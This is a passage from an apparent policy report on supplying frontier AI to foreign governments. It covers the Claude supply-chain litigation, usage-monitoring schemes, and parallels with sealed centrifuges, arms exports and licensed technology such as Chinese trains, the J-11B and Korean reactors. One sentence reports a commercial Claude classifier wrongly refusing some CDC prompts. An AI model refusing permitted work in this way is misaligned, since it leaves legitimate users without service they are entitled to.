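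On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

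On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

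In its dispute with Anthropic, the department objected to a supplier having any say over military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* also sides with the government, arguing that a vendor that can withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Secrecy doesn't explain the dispute well, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude.

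A foreign defence ministry has an even stronger reason than the Pentagon to object to limits on use, since its supplier answers to another state. But most recipients would have less bargaining power than the Pentagon, which could threaten Anthropic's business with every American defence contractor. A small state that wants access badly enough may sign limits that the Pentagon rejected, though it might not respect them in secret.

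### Ways to monitor without reading everything

Someone usually has to read a government's requests to a model to check what the answers are for. Those requests can reveal whom the government is watching, which of its weapons are broken and what it doesn't know about an enemy. Reading more of them helps the provider enforce its conditions but exposes more of the buyer's secrets. Automated classifiers, outside auditors and locked logs would each give the provider some information without showing it the full text.

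A classifier could read every request on the buyer's side and send the provider only a daily count of suspicious ones. Suppose a defence ministry sends a million requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the upper limit Anthropic gave for its newest distillation classifier. The count would be about 1,000 on an ordinary day. If the ministry made ten forbidden requests and the classifier caught them all, the count would rise to about 1,010. The provider wouldn't notice, because random variation typically moves the count by about 30. It would notice if 50,000 of the requests were forbidden, because the count would jump to about 51,000.

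Counts can therefore reveal a large programme but not a few decisions about whom to kill. They depend on a classifier that recognises surveillance from the text, which is difficult, as the translated phone call shows. Counts can also harm the buyer. If flagged requests tripled one week, a foreign company would learn that the ministry was preparing something.

Claude Gov has the closest thing to such a system in use. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The scores might help the department supervise its own staff, but the provider can't use them to detect a breach that the department has ordered. Letting the classifier block requests would protect the provider better but cause more mistakes. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American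 public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

**Outside auditors.** An auditor could read the requests and tell the provider only whether the buyer had broken the rules. Covington's review for Microsoft was a much weaker version, because Microsoft chose the firm and the firm never saw the ministry's files. An auditor who saw classified files would need a security clearance from the buyer's government. That government could reject any auditor it disliked, and its secrecy laws might make it a crime for the auditor to report a breach. The parties could agree to allow a yes-or-no report, but the provider would have to trust an auditor the buyer had approved, without seeing any evidence.

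Arms inspectors have run into a milder form of the same problem, as some partners restrict inspectors' access to storage sites. Since 2022 the Pentagon has let partners in hostile environments count their own weapons and report the result. This can work for missiles because an inspector can recount them later. But an auditor who wasn't allowed to see last year's AI requests can review them later only if there is a complete log.

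**Logs opened only on suspicion.** The buyer could keep such a log, encrypted, on its own computers and send the provider a daily fingerprint of it, like the ones that identify approved software in a sealed installation. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the requests. If an inspector opened the log two years later, a fresh fingerprint would have to match the old one, so any change to the log would show, as tampering does with the seals on missile containers. The software that runs the model would also have to write the log, so that the buyer couldn't leave requests out.

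If the buyer refuses to open the log, the provider can treat the refusal as a breach, as Blue Lantern does, and suspend access without proving what happened. A ministry that had done nothing wrong might still accept suspension to protect its secrets, so the agreement would need a high threshold for demanding access. Without one, a rival state could plant an accusation and use the provider's inspectors to spy on the ministry.

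The harder problem is getting grounds for suspicion in the first place. In the Microsoft case, they came from journalists and their sources. American officials learned of 12 of the 158 incidents in the Golden Sentry file from news reports or social media, and foreign partners reported another 15 themselves. In a state without a free press, where officials who talk to reporters go to prison, there might never be grounds to open the log.

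Locked logs still look like the best of these options for police forces and civilian ministries, because they reveal almost nothing as long as the buyer follows the rules. A classifier's count could provide some grounds for suspicion that journalists can't. For classified military work, neither seems likely to satisfy a buyer like the Pentagon, which rejected limits even when they came with no outside monitoring.

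### What a provider can check and what it must trust

A provider can check promises about identity, quantity and place. It can confirm which ministry holds an account and how many tokens the account uses, and an inspector can confirm that the chips are still in the agreed building. A provider can also check some promises about purpose by turning them into promises about quantity. The Israeli programme was reportedly meant to analyse millions of phone calls a day. At 1,000 tokens per call, even one million calls would need a billion tokens a day, which is 50 times what the forty hospitals in the earlier example use. The cap that would keep an AI laboratory off the hospitals' account would therefore also block a programme of that size.

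A promise not to use a hosted model for surveillance or repression is harder to check, and the provider mostly has to enforce it by suspending access after someone discovers a breach. As with the frontier premium, the threat of suspension is weak if the buyer can easily replace the service. Unit 8200 needed storage, which several companies sell, so it could leave quickly. The seller also has to be willing to act, and $46 billion of arms sales during open investigations suggests that governments often aren't, at least with important partners.

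Suspension is easier to use when a government's agencies have separate accounts. Microsoft could cut off particular subscriptions while it continued to help defend Israel's networks against cyberattacks. If a recipient's police and hospitals have separate accounts, the provider can suspend the police account without stopping the hospitals' prescription checks. It then has to make sure that the police don't use the hospitals' account, which is another reason to cap that account's usage.

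A provider can't see when a foreign government breaks a promise about secret military use, or any promise about a model whose weights the government holds, so it has to rely on trust. A contract may still restrain officials who care about the law or fear a leak. But if the provider couldn't tolerate a particular use, such as an attack on another country's power grid, it would have to withhold the capability rather than count on a promise.

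## Sealed technology in uranium enrichment and arms exports

Nuclear suppliers and arms exporters have long tried to sell machines without giving buyers the ability to make them. In what is called black-box supply, the buyer may use the machine but not open it. Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for an AI access deal, because the same machines can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs.

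### How a sealed enrichment plant works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons typically need about 90%. In a gas centrifuge, a uranium gas spins inside a rotor and the heavier molecules drift toward the wall, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant connects many in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

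In a black-box plant, the supplier makes the centrifuges in its own factory, ships them sealed, installs them and does any work that involves opening one. The host country's staff feed in uranium and receive enriched uranium for fuel. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, judged this a viable way to use the technology without spreading it. Centrifuges suit this approach well because the rotor, bearings and other sensitive parts are inside an outer casing and the machines need no maintenance, so local staff have no ordinary reason to open them. Anyone who did would learn only part of the design, because the manufacturing methods and fine tolerances that make advanced machines reliable aren't visible.

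Europe's main enrichment companies buy sealed centrifuges from a supplier they jointly own. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971 to develop centrifuges. Urenco later moved its design knowledge into the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) and sold half of it to Areva, a French nuclear company. ETC makes the centrifuges, and its two owners use them to enrich uranium for customers. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that under the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005, the three founding governments and France must keep the owners from getting more classified information than they need to run their plants safely. Areva therefore couldn't see how the centrifuges worked, even though it owned half of ETC.

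Some knowledge still gets out when centrifuges are sealed. According to Glaser, an operator could easily find out some things without opening a machine, including how fast its rotor spins, how much gas the machine takes in and how well it separates the isotopes. The operator also learns most of the principles behind the cascade and, gradually, how to run a modern plant. Hibbs and Rengifo write that ETC has also had to share some classified information with the people who assemble the centrifuges and with nuclear regulators, who want to know that a plant is safe. In the United States, a small number of people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Urenco's American subsidiary received this information.

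Black-box supply has a short record, under conditions that favoured the supplier. When Glaser wrote, ETC was supplying plants in France and the United States, and Russia had been exporting small plants to China since the 1990s. All three recipients already had nuclear weapons, so anything they learned from the plants would have mattered little for proliferation. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*, notes that Urenco's technology has never been supplied on these terms to a country without its own knowledge of centrifuge design. China later built its own centrifuges alongside the Russian ones, but it had begun centrifuge research long before the Russian machines arrived, so its success doesn't show how much it learned from the sealed plants.

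A country can also own part of an enrichment business without having any centrifuges on its soil. At Angarsk in Siberia, Russia set up a company in which foreign partners can together hold up to 49%. The company gets enriched uranium under contract from a separate, wholly Russian plant at the same site. The partners get assured fuel but no access to the technology, which makes the arrangement more like an API than a sealed installation. But the Russian shareholder holds a majority and can make every strategic decision alone, so a partner worried about dependence on Russia gains little.

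Glaser doubts that cheap fuel is enough to keep countries from wanting their own enrichment plants. Enrichment is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. If a country paid $500 per unit instead of the market price of $125, its electricity would cost less than 10% more. A government may consider independence worth the extra cost. Glaser concludes that a division between suppliers and clients can last only if the clients broadly support it.

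### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation gives each batch of uranium a value that depends on its fraction x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)].

A plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, the depleted uranium left over. The work required is

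SWU = P · V(x_P) + T · V(x_T) − F · V(x_F).

The total uranium and the uranium-235 must each balance, so F = P · (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P.

To make one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails at 0.3%, a plant needs about 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The work is

1.76 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

If the plant stopped at 5%, the same feed would give 19.1 kilograms of reactor fuel and take 137 SWU. The table shows how the work accumulates.

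| Uranium-235 | Product from 218 kg of natural uranium | Work done so far | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium happens in the early stages because they process the most material. By the time the uranium is enriched to 5% uranium-235, the plant has removed more than nine-tenths of the uranium it started with.

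The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the rough amount for one bomb. At 90% enrichment, that is about 28 kilograms of uranium. Producing it takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium but only 1,500 from fuel already enriched to 5%. A lecture from Princeton University (2007) puts the enrichment needed for each gigawatt of nuclear power, roughly one large reactor, at 150,000 SWU a year. An enrichment plant with that capacity could do 5,400 SWU of work in 13 days and 1,500 in less than four.

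These times are lower limits. To enrich beyond 5%, the operators of a plant designed to stop there would have to reconnect its cascades or pass the uranium through them several times, and inspectors might notice. But a state that took over the plant wouldn't need to know how to build a centrifuge to do this, because the seal protects only the design and doesn't limit what the machines can produce.

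More efficient centrifuges make the problem worse because fewer are needed to make a bomb. According to Squassoni, the only American-designed centrifuges now operating in the United States each do about 350 SWU a year, compared with 8 to 10 for the Iranian machines that most worry American officials. At those rates, about 15 of the American machines could do the enrichment for one bomb in a year, while Iran would need 540 to 670 of its own.

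### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that could lead to the first sealed enrichment plant in a country with no centrifuge technology of its own. It is a "123 agreement", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs American nuclear cooperation. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed it on 20 July, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

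The agreement does not itself approve an enrichment plant. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. After the study, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", according to an analysis of the published text by the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. A plant with American technology could enrich uranium up to 5%, or up to 20% if the governments complete another study of that level. At 20%, only a tenth of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium would remain.

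If the first study favours enrichment, the United States might build and run the plant itself, so that Saudi staff would have no direct access to the centrifuges. If it doesn't, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Arms Control Association cites. The details may be in two confidential letters that accompany the agreement.

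The administration's public statements are hard to reconcile with this text. President Trump wrote on 23 July that the deal would include no enrichment. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, said a few days later that all enrichment would take place in the United States and none on Saudi soil. In November 2025, Wright had also said there was "no enrichment", although the Arms Control Association notes that he may have been referring only to an earlier joint declaration. Trump's statement is accurate only in that the agreement does not by itself transfer enrichment equipment. The text does not support Waltz's statement, because it explicitly provides for talks on transferring sensitive facilities to Saudi Arabia.

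The Arms Control Association objects mainly to the inspection terms. Saudi Arabia doesn't have to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement in force in 144 countries that gives the IAEA wider access, including to places where it suspects undeclared work. Instead, a special safeguards agreement lets inspectors visit sites involved in the American cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. These inspections could detect diversion from a joint plant, but they would be much less useful for finding a secret plant where Saudi engineers might apply what they had learned.

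The Arms Control Association also worries that Saudi officials could learn about the sealed technology during the feasibility study, when their own regulator reviews the plant's safety, or when they declare the plant to the IAEA. If relations broke down, the government could seize the building. The concern is real because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would match an Iranian bomb "as soon as possible". Squassoni adds that IAEA inspectors insist on entering the cascade halls, so Saudi Arabia might have to give foreign inspectors more access to a plant on its soil than its own staff had.

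The administration replies that the agreement protects against proliferation and helps American industry. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) quotes Wright saying that it upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". In its formal assessment, the administration acknowledges the crown prince's remarks but points to repeated Saudi commitments to peaceful use. Supporters also argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this, partly because Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of Russian fuel and would lose those fuel sales if the customer could enrich its own uranium.

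Nephew (2026), a former American deputy envoy for Iran, takes a position between the two in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*. Nephew thinks black-boxing has considerable merit, because a state with a reliable fuel supply has less reason to build its own plant, but would accept weaker inspections only if Saudi Arabia gave up enrichment. A sealed reactor is a much smaller risk than a sealed centrifuge plant, because extracting bomb material from a reactor's fuel requires other facilities, while centrifuges can start making it immediately.

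The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. House Democrats had introduced such a resolution by 17 September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey followed on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*).

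On 1 December the senators expected a vote within about a week on the resolution to block the agreement. In *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, Zengerle (2026) thought the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to take effect later in December. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so the next Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out. The White House says cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the agreement contains no such condition.

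### How centrifuge knowledge spread anyway

The most famous leak of centrifuge technology came from the supplier's side. In 1972, A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He helped translate secret German centrifuge documents, and at the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Sealing exported machines would not have prevented this, because Khan did not need to open a machine to get the designs.

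Some scholars think such stories exaggerate the importance of theft. The basic ideas were public from early on. According to WISE International, the Smyth report, an official American account of the atomic bomb project from 1945, led several countries to begin enrichment research. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union, later rebuilt the Soviet design at the University of Virginia. His 1960 report describing it was a more practical guide than the Smyth report, and the American government didn't classify it.

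Copies of Zippe's report circulated widely. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later recalled getting one from an Italian on the original distribution list. American officials also arranged briefings for British visitors, which helped start the British programme that became part of Urenco. The technology Khan stole therefore derived partly from work that anyone could have read about.

Countries also didn't always need a large organisation to get started. Australia began its centrifuge work with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in the first three years. Nine countries that aren't known to have immediately sought weapons developed centrifuges, and their histories suggest that public information and fairly basic engineering were enough.

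Glaser's comparison of centrifuge programmes also suggests that countries can develop the technology independently. Programmes typically took 15 to 20 years to get from initial research to a working pilot plant, and outside help, even stolen designs, seems to have saved only a few of those years. The comparison can't show how each programme would have fared without help, and a few years could still matter a great deal in a crisis.

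Having the designs wasn't enough either. Libya bought designs and parts from Khan's network but gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Unlike Pakistan, it had few engineers who could turn the designs into machines. A leak therefore most helps countries that already have some of the skills, and they are also the most likely to succeed without it.

### How arms exporters seal their products

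Modern weapons depend on software, so exporters can deliver a working aircraft without the source code, the version of its software that people can read. The buyer gets only the version that computers run, which is much harder to understand or change. Exporters may also put the most sensitive electronics in sealed modules that only the manufacturer repairs. If someone opens a module, tamper protection can erase its cryptographic keys or at least leave visible damage.

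Another method is to sell a weaker version. The Soviet Union exported the MiG-23MS, a fighter with the radar of the older MiG-21 and no medium-range missiles. If a buyer took it apart or let an enemy examine it, the best Soviet equipment stayed secret. But the buyer's pilots had to fight without that equipment, which could get them killed. A provider that shares an older AI model puts the recipient at a similar but milder disadvantage.

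The seal appears to have held in military satellite navigation. The American GPS network sends an encrypted signal that is harder to fake than the civilian one. Approved allies buy receivers containing a tamper-resistant security module, which needs keys from the United States. The keys reach users in encrypted form, so even the people who load them can't read them. If the United States stops supplying keys, the receiver can use only the civilian signal. There is no public record of an ally extracting the protected design, although an ally that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

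Allies get the benefit of GPS while the United States keeps control, which is close to the best outcome an AI provider could hope for from a sealed installation that renews its key online. The seal kept the technology secret, but the European Union still built its own satellite network, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on a system that the American military controls.

The F-35 fighter shows that buyers will accept tight restrictions on a product they badly want. Britain, a partner in its development, threatened in 2006 to pull out if it couldn't get the technology it needed to operate the aircraft independently. In 2009 the United States said that no partner would get the source code, but Britain still bought the aircraft. British staff now work at an American base on the data files listing the radars that the aircraft's sensors may encounter. This arrangement resembles hosted customization,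 in which the buyer adapts the product while the seller keeps the program.

No customer is publicly known to have copied the F-35, but information about it has leaked from American contractors. American prosecutors accused Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, of helping hackers steal the contractors' data on several military aircraft, including the F-35, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016. As with Khan, the theft did not require access to the sealed product.

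South Korea ordered 40 F-35s in 2014 and hoped for American help with a domestic fighter, the KF-21. In 2015 the United States refused to transfer four important technologies, including a radar that steers its beam electronically. South Korea then developed the radar itself, with some foreign help in testing, and presented a prototype in 2020. The KF-21 first flew in 2022.

South Korea had worked on such radars before the refusal, so the five years to a prototype don't measure how long a country starting from nothing would need. South Korea may have got the radar later than it would have through an American transfer. But the refusal gave it a reason to pay for a capability it could later use without American permission.

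Broken seals can also lead to disputes. In 2011 American officials investigated whether South Korea had opened the Tiger Eye, a sealed sensor on its American-made F-15K fighters, without authorisation. South Korea denied it. A damaged seal doesn't show whether someone broke it deliberately or what they learned.

A buyer can also keep using a sealed product after relations collapse. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution and stopped supplying parts afterwards. Iran still used the aircraft in its war with Iraq. The fleet slowly shrank, but Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades with parts taken from other aircraft, smuggled in or made in Iran.

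### What carries over to AI

The strongest parallel between sealed centrifuges and sealed AI models is that the seal protects the design but does not prevent misuse. A state that seized an enrichment plant could make bomb material without understanding how the centrifuges work. Similarly, if a sealed AI model's safety filters failed, a state could use the model for cyberattacks without access to its weights.

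The enrichment and arms cases also suggest that providers should worry about their own staff and contractors at least as much as about recipients. Khan and the hackers linked to Su Bin stole information from the supplier's side. An AI company could seal its installations abroad well and still lose the weights from its own offices. Regulators, repair staff and inspectors also need some access, and each exception creates another way for the secret to leak.

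The comparison is weaker for inspection. Uranium doesn't disappear in an enrichment plant, so the feed must equal the product plus the tails. If a plant takes in 218 kilograms and its records account for 210, inspectors know to look for the other eight. They can also measure whether the product is enriched to 5% or 20%. Squassoni warns that missing material is notoriously hard to detect in practice, but inspectors at least have something to measure. With AI, nothing goes missing when someone copies a model's weights, and no single measurement shows whether a model's capability is safe.

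The products differ even more. Having enriched uranium, or burning it in a reactor, doesn't bring the host any closer to building a centrifuge. But even if a model's weights are perfectly sealed, its outputs can be used to teach another model, as the adviser's were in the experiment described earlier.

Stolen AI models can also be used sooner than stolen centrifuge designs. A thief who copies a model's weights can run them as soon as suitable computers are available, whereas Pakistan needed years to turn stolen centrifuge designs into a plant, and Libya never managed it. But a stolen model may fall behind free ones within a year if frontier development continues, while a good centrifuge design stays useful for decades.

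Enriching uranium to 5% for reactor fuel takes 71% of the separative work needed for a bomb. Training a general AI model takes an even larger share of the compute needed for a specialised one. The training run in the earlier example, for a model like DeepSeek-R1, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning that model on 6.4 billion tokens would take 6 × 37 billion × 6.4 billion, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, which is less than 0.05% as much. Adding a dangerous skill may also require scarce data or long reinforcement learning.

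Countries that receive nuclear fuel can store it, which gives them an advantage over countries that receive AI services. Glaser describes a fuel bank with about 60 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a standard reactor for about three years. A country that lost its supplier would have that long to find another. A health ministry can't stockpile an AI's answers in the same way, because its patients and clerks haven't asked the questions yet. To protect the ministry against a cut-off for three years, the provider would have to leave a working model in the country.

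## When licensed foreign technology produced domestic competitors

Many exporters sell a licence that lets the buyer make the product, usually with drawings, training and some parts from the seller. Some buyers later competed with the companies that taught them, while others had access to the technology for decades and still depended on a foreign supplier. An AI provider would want to know in advance which outcome to expect.

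### How a country absorbs a technology

A country usually starts by importing the finished product. Its workers then assemble the product from imported kits, and local factories gradually replace the imported parts. Later, its engineers redesign the product, and the country may export its own version. Each step adds to what the country would keep if the supplier left. Assembly teaches workers how the parts fit together, but to redesign a part, engineers have to understand why it was designed that way.

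How much a recipient can do with licensed technology depends heavily on what it already knows. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. The paper cites an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A company builds absorptive capacity by doing its own research and manufacturing, and by sending staff for advanced training. Brief exposure isn't enough, and a company that fails to invest early may find it very hard to catch up.

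*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that China spent heavily on foreign technology between the 1950s and the 1990s but put little effort into learning from it. In 2006, official policy began to call for "re-innovation", in which Chinese engineers would study imported technology, absorb it and turn it into new products.

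### High-speed trains in China

China's Ministry of Railways bought foreign high-speed trains together with the technology to build them. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada won contracts in August 2004, according to METRO Magazine's *Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier win China contracts* (2004), and Siemens of Germany followed in 2005. The ministry could demand a lot because it controlled a huge market and had four suppliers to choose from. The winning companies had to transfer their key technology, let the trains carry a Chinese trademark and hand over later improvements, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*.

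According to *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016), the contracts typically provided blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training for engineers, and joint work on adapting each train to Chinese conditions. The suppliers kept back the design principles and the data behind them, so Chinese engineers learned how to build the trains but had to work out for themselves why the designs worked. One contract with Kawasaki covered 60 trains and technology worth 600 million yuan, or less than $100 million.

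It is hard to say how much the Chinese companies copied without permission. They could patent improvements to the transferred technology but not the technology itself. Starting in 2010, Kawasaki complained that newer Chinese trains were largely modified versions of its own design, but no court settled the question.

The Chinese companies also did a lot of development themselves, often with universities. In 2008 the railway and science ministries agreed to develop technology for trains running at 350 kilometres per hour. Lin and colleagues call this a significant advance on the imported technology, which they say was limited to 250. That overstates the gap, because Siemens had designed its train for more than 300.

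Beijing later merged the two main licensees into one state company, CRRC. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), a critical report from an American think tank, put CRRC's share of China's high-speed rail market at about 95%. This share is a poor measure of CRRC's technical ability, because procurement rules increasingly penalised foreign bids and the government subsidised CRRC heavily. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged that China had developed globally competitive rail companies in under a decade, and credited both the transferred technology and Chinese government spending.

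### The Su-27 fighter and the J-11B

In 1996 Russia licensed the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation to build 200 Su-27 fighters. The licence barred China from exporting them and excluded the engines, radar and avionics (the aircraft's electronics), which China had to keep buying from Russia. FAS's *J-11 [Su-27 FLANKER]* puts the price at $650 million for technical documents and $850 million for parts and equipment, though other accounts give higher totals.

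The head of the Sukhoi design bureau negotiated the deal without the Russian government's approval and then presented it as already settled, according to Saunders and Wiseman's *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies* (2011). Russia's arms industry badly needed the money. An AI company short of revenue might also offer a foreign government more than its home government would like.

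Shenyang built its first two aircraft so poorly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. It finished only five in the first three years, but by 2002 it was assembling them to a high standard. By late 2004 it had delivered 95 to the Chinese air force. It had also learned to make many of the parts itself, so the Russian supplier put fewer in each kit.

Russia accepted that, but cancelled the rest of the order after discovering that China was secretly reverse-engineering the aircraft. The Chinese version, the J-11B, was to have Chinese engines, radar and avionics, which the contract didn't allow. China answered that the J-11B was a new aircraft with better electronics, composite materials and more advanced weapons. Both sides were partly right, since the airframe came from the Su-27 but Chinese engineers had developed many of the systems inside it.

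Chinese industry sources said that about 90% of the J-11B's parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. Saunders and Wiseman are sceptical, because Russian authorities had arrested several Chinese citizens for trying to smuggle out Su-27 spare parts. *AeroIndia 2009* (domain-b, 2009) reports that the J-11B also still used a Russian engine. The Chinese alternative nearly matched its performance but took twice as long to reach the same thrust, which could kill a pilot who had to restart an engine in flight.

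From 2006 Russia refused to transfer any substantial new military aviation technology to China, but the two governments settled their differences in the early 2010s. In 2015 Russia agreed to sell China 24 of its newer Su-35 fighters for $2 billion. Kashin (2016) notes that China would also be able to judge its own aircraft against them. China had broken the licence and still gained access to a better product within a decade, so a provider can't assume that the threat of losing future models will deter copying.

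### Reactors in South Korea

South Korea had nuclear expertise long before it licensed a reactor design. It started up a small American research reactor in 1962 and had trained 237 people abroad by 1964. By 1968 its researchers could make fuel rods in the laboratory, according to *Technological Catching-up of Nuclear Power Plant in Korea* (Lee and Lee, 2016).

Ahn and Han's *Korean Experience in Self-Reliance for Nuclear Power Technology* describes what happened next as engineers in the Korean industry saw it. Foreign companies had full responsibility for the first three power reactors, and Korean firms did only minor building work. For the next six, the Korean utility managed the projects with foreign help, and local firms supplied more of the engineering and equipment. In 1987 Korea signed a ten-year technology transfer agreement with Combustion Engineering, an American company that later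 became part of Westinghouse. Companies selling reactors outnumbered countries buying them, so Korea could make the transfer a condition of its order.

The agreement gave Korea much more than China's rail companies got. It covered design calculations, patent licences and computer programs, including their source code. Korean engineers practised by repeating the supplier's design work, then designed two reactors jointly with the supplier's staff. They led the design of the next two, with the Americans as consultants. South Korea eventually built 12 reactors of its standard design and developed a larger one, the APR1400, from a later Combustion Engineering model.

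The dispute was over what Korea could do with technology it had received legally, and nobody has shown that it copied anything secretly. The licence let Korea develop variants for its own use, but exporting them required a new arrangement with Westinghouse, according to World Nuclear News' *KHNP aims for global markets*. When the United Arab Emirates ordered four APR1400s in 2009, Westinghouse took part as a "technology provider" and reportedly received about $2 billion for equipment, according to Asia Business Daily. Westinghouse also handled the American export controls.

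Korea later pursued Czech and Polish orders without Westinghouse, which sued in October 2022, claiming that the APR1400 reactor still contained its technology. A court dismissed the case in September 2023 because only the US attorney general can enforce the export law, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse reaches agreement on IP with Korean companies*. The court did not decide whose technology it was. The companies settled in January 2025 on terms that remain confidential, according to Steptoe (2025), the Korean companies' law firm. Korea signed the Czech contract that June.

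Westinghouse kept some influence over Korean exports for more than three decades after the first licence. A reactor is a large public project that needs government permits, so a licensor can easily find out about a sale. If a state developed a model from licensed weights and passed it on, the transfer would be much harder to notice.

### How much joint ventures and required transfers taught

Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much the rail contracts stimulated Chinese innovation. The two state train makers had 33 subsidiaries in 25 cities. Using patents filed between 1996 and 2011, Lin and colleagues compared the years before and after 2004, cities with and without a subsidiary, and technologies the contracts did and didn't cover. Economists call this a triple-difference estimate.

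Suppose patents in the transferred technologies grew by 80% in the receiving cities while other patents there grew by 30%, a difference of 50 percentage points. If patents in the transferred technologies also outgrew others by 10 points elsewhere, something besides the contracts probably caused 10 of the 50 points, which leaves an effect of about 40 points.

Patents rose by an estimated 42%. The estimate fell to 20% without patents from the train makers and their certified suppliers, so other companies seem to have learned too. Cities with strong university research in relevant fields had much larger increases, even if none of their companies had received foreign technology, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters. As a check, Lin and colleagues ran the test 100 times on randomly chosen technologies and found a significant increase only three times.

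The results don't show that the foreign technology caused the whole increase, because China was also spending heavily on railways, which gave companies in those cities a reason to invent even without a licence. Patents are a rough measure of ability, and the effect was larger for minor technical changes (38%) than for full inventions (27%).

The car industry provides a more direct measure of what domestic companies learned from foreign partners. China long required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese companies and capped their stake at 50%. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that knowledge gained through these ownership links accounts for 8.3% of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars from 2001 to 2014.

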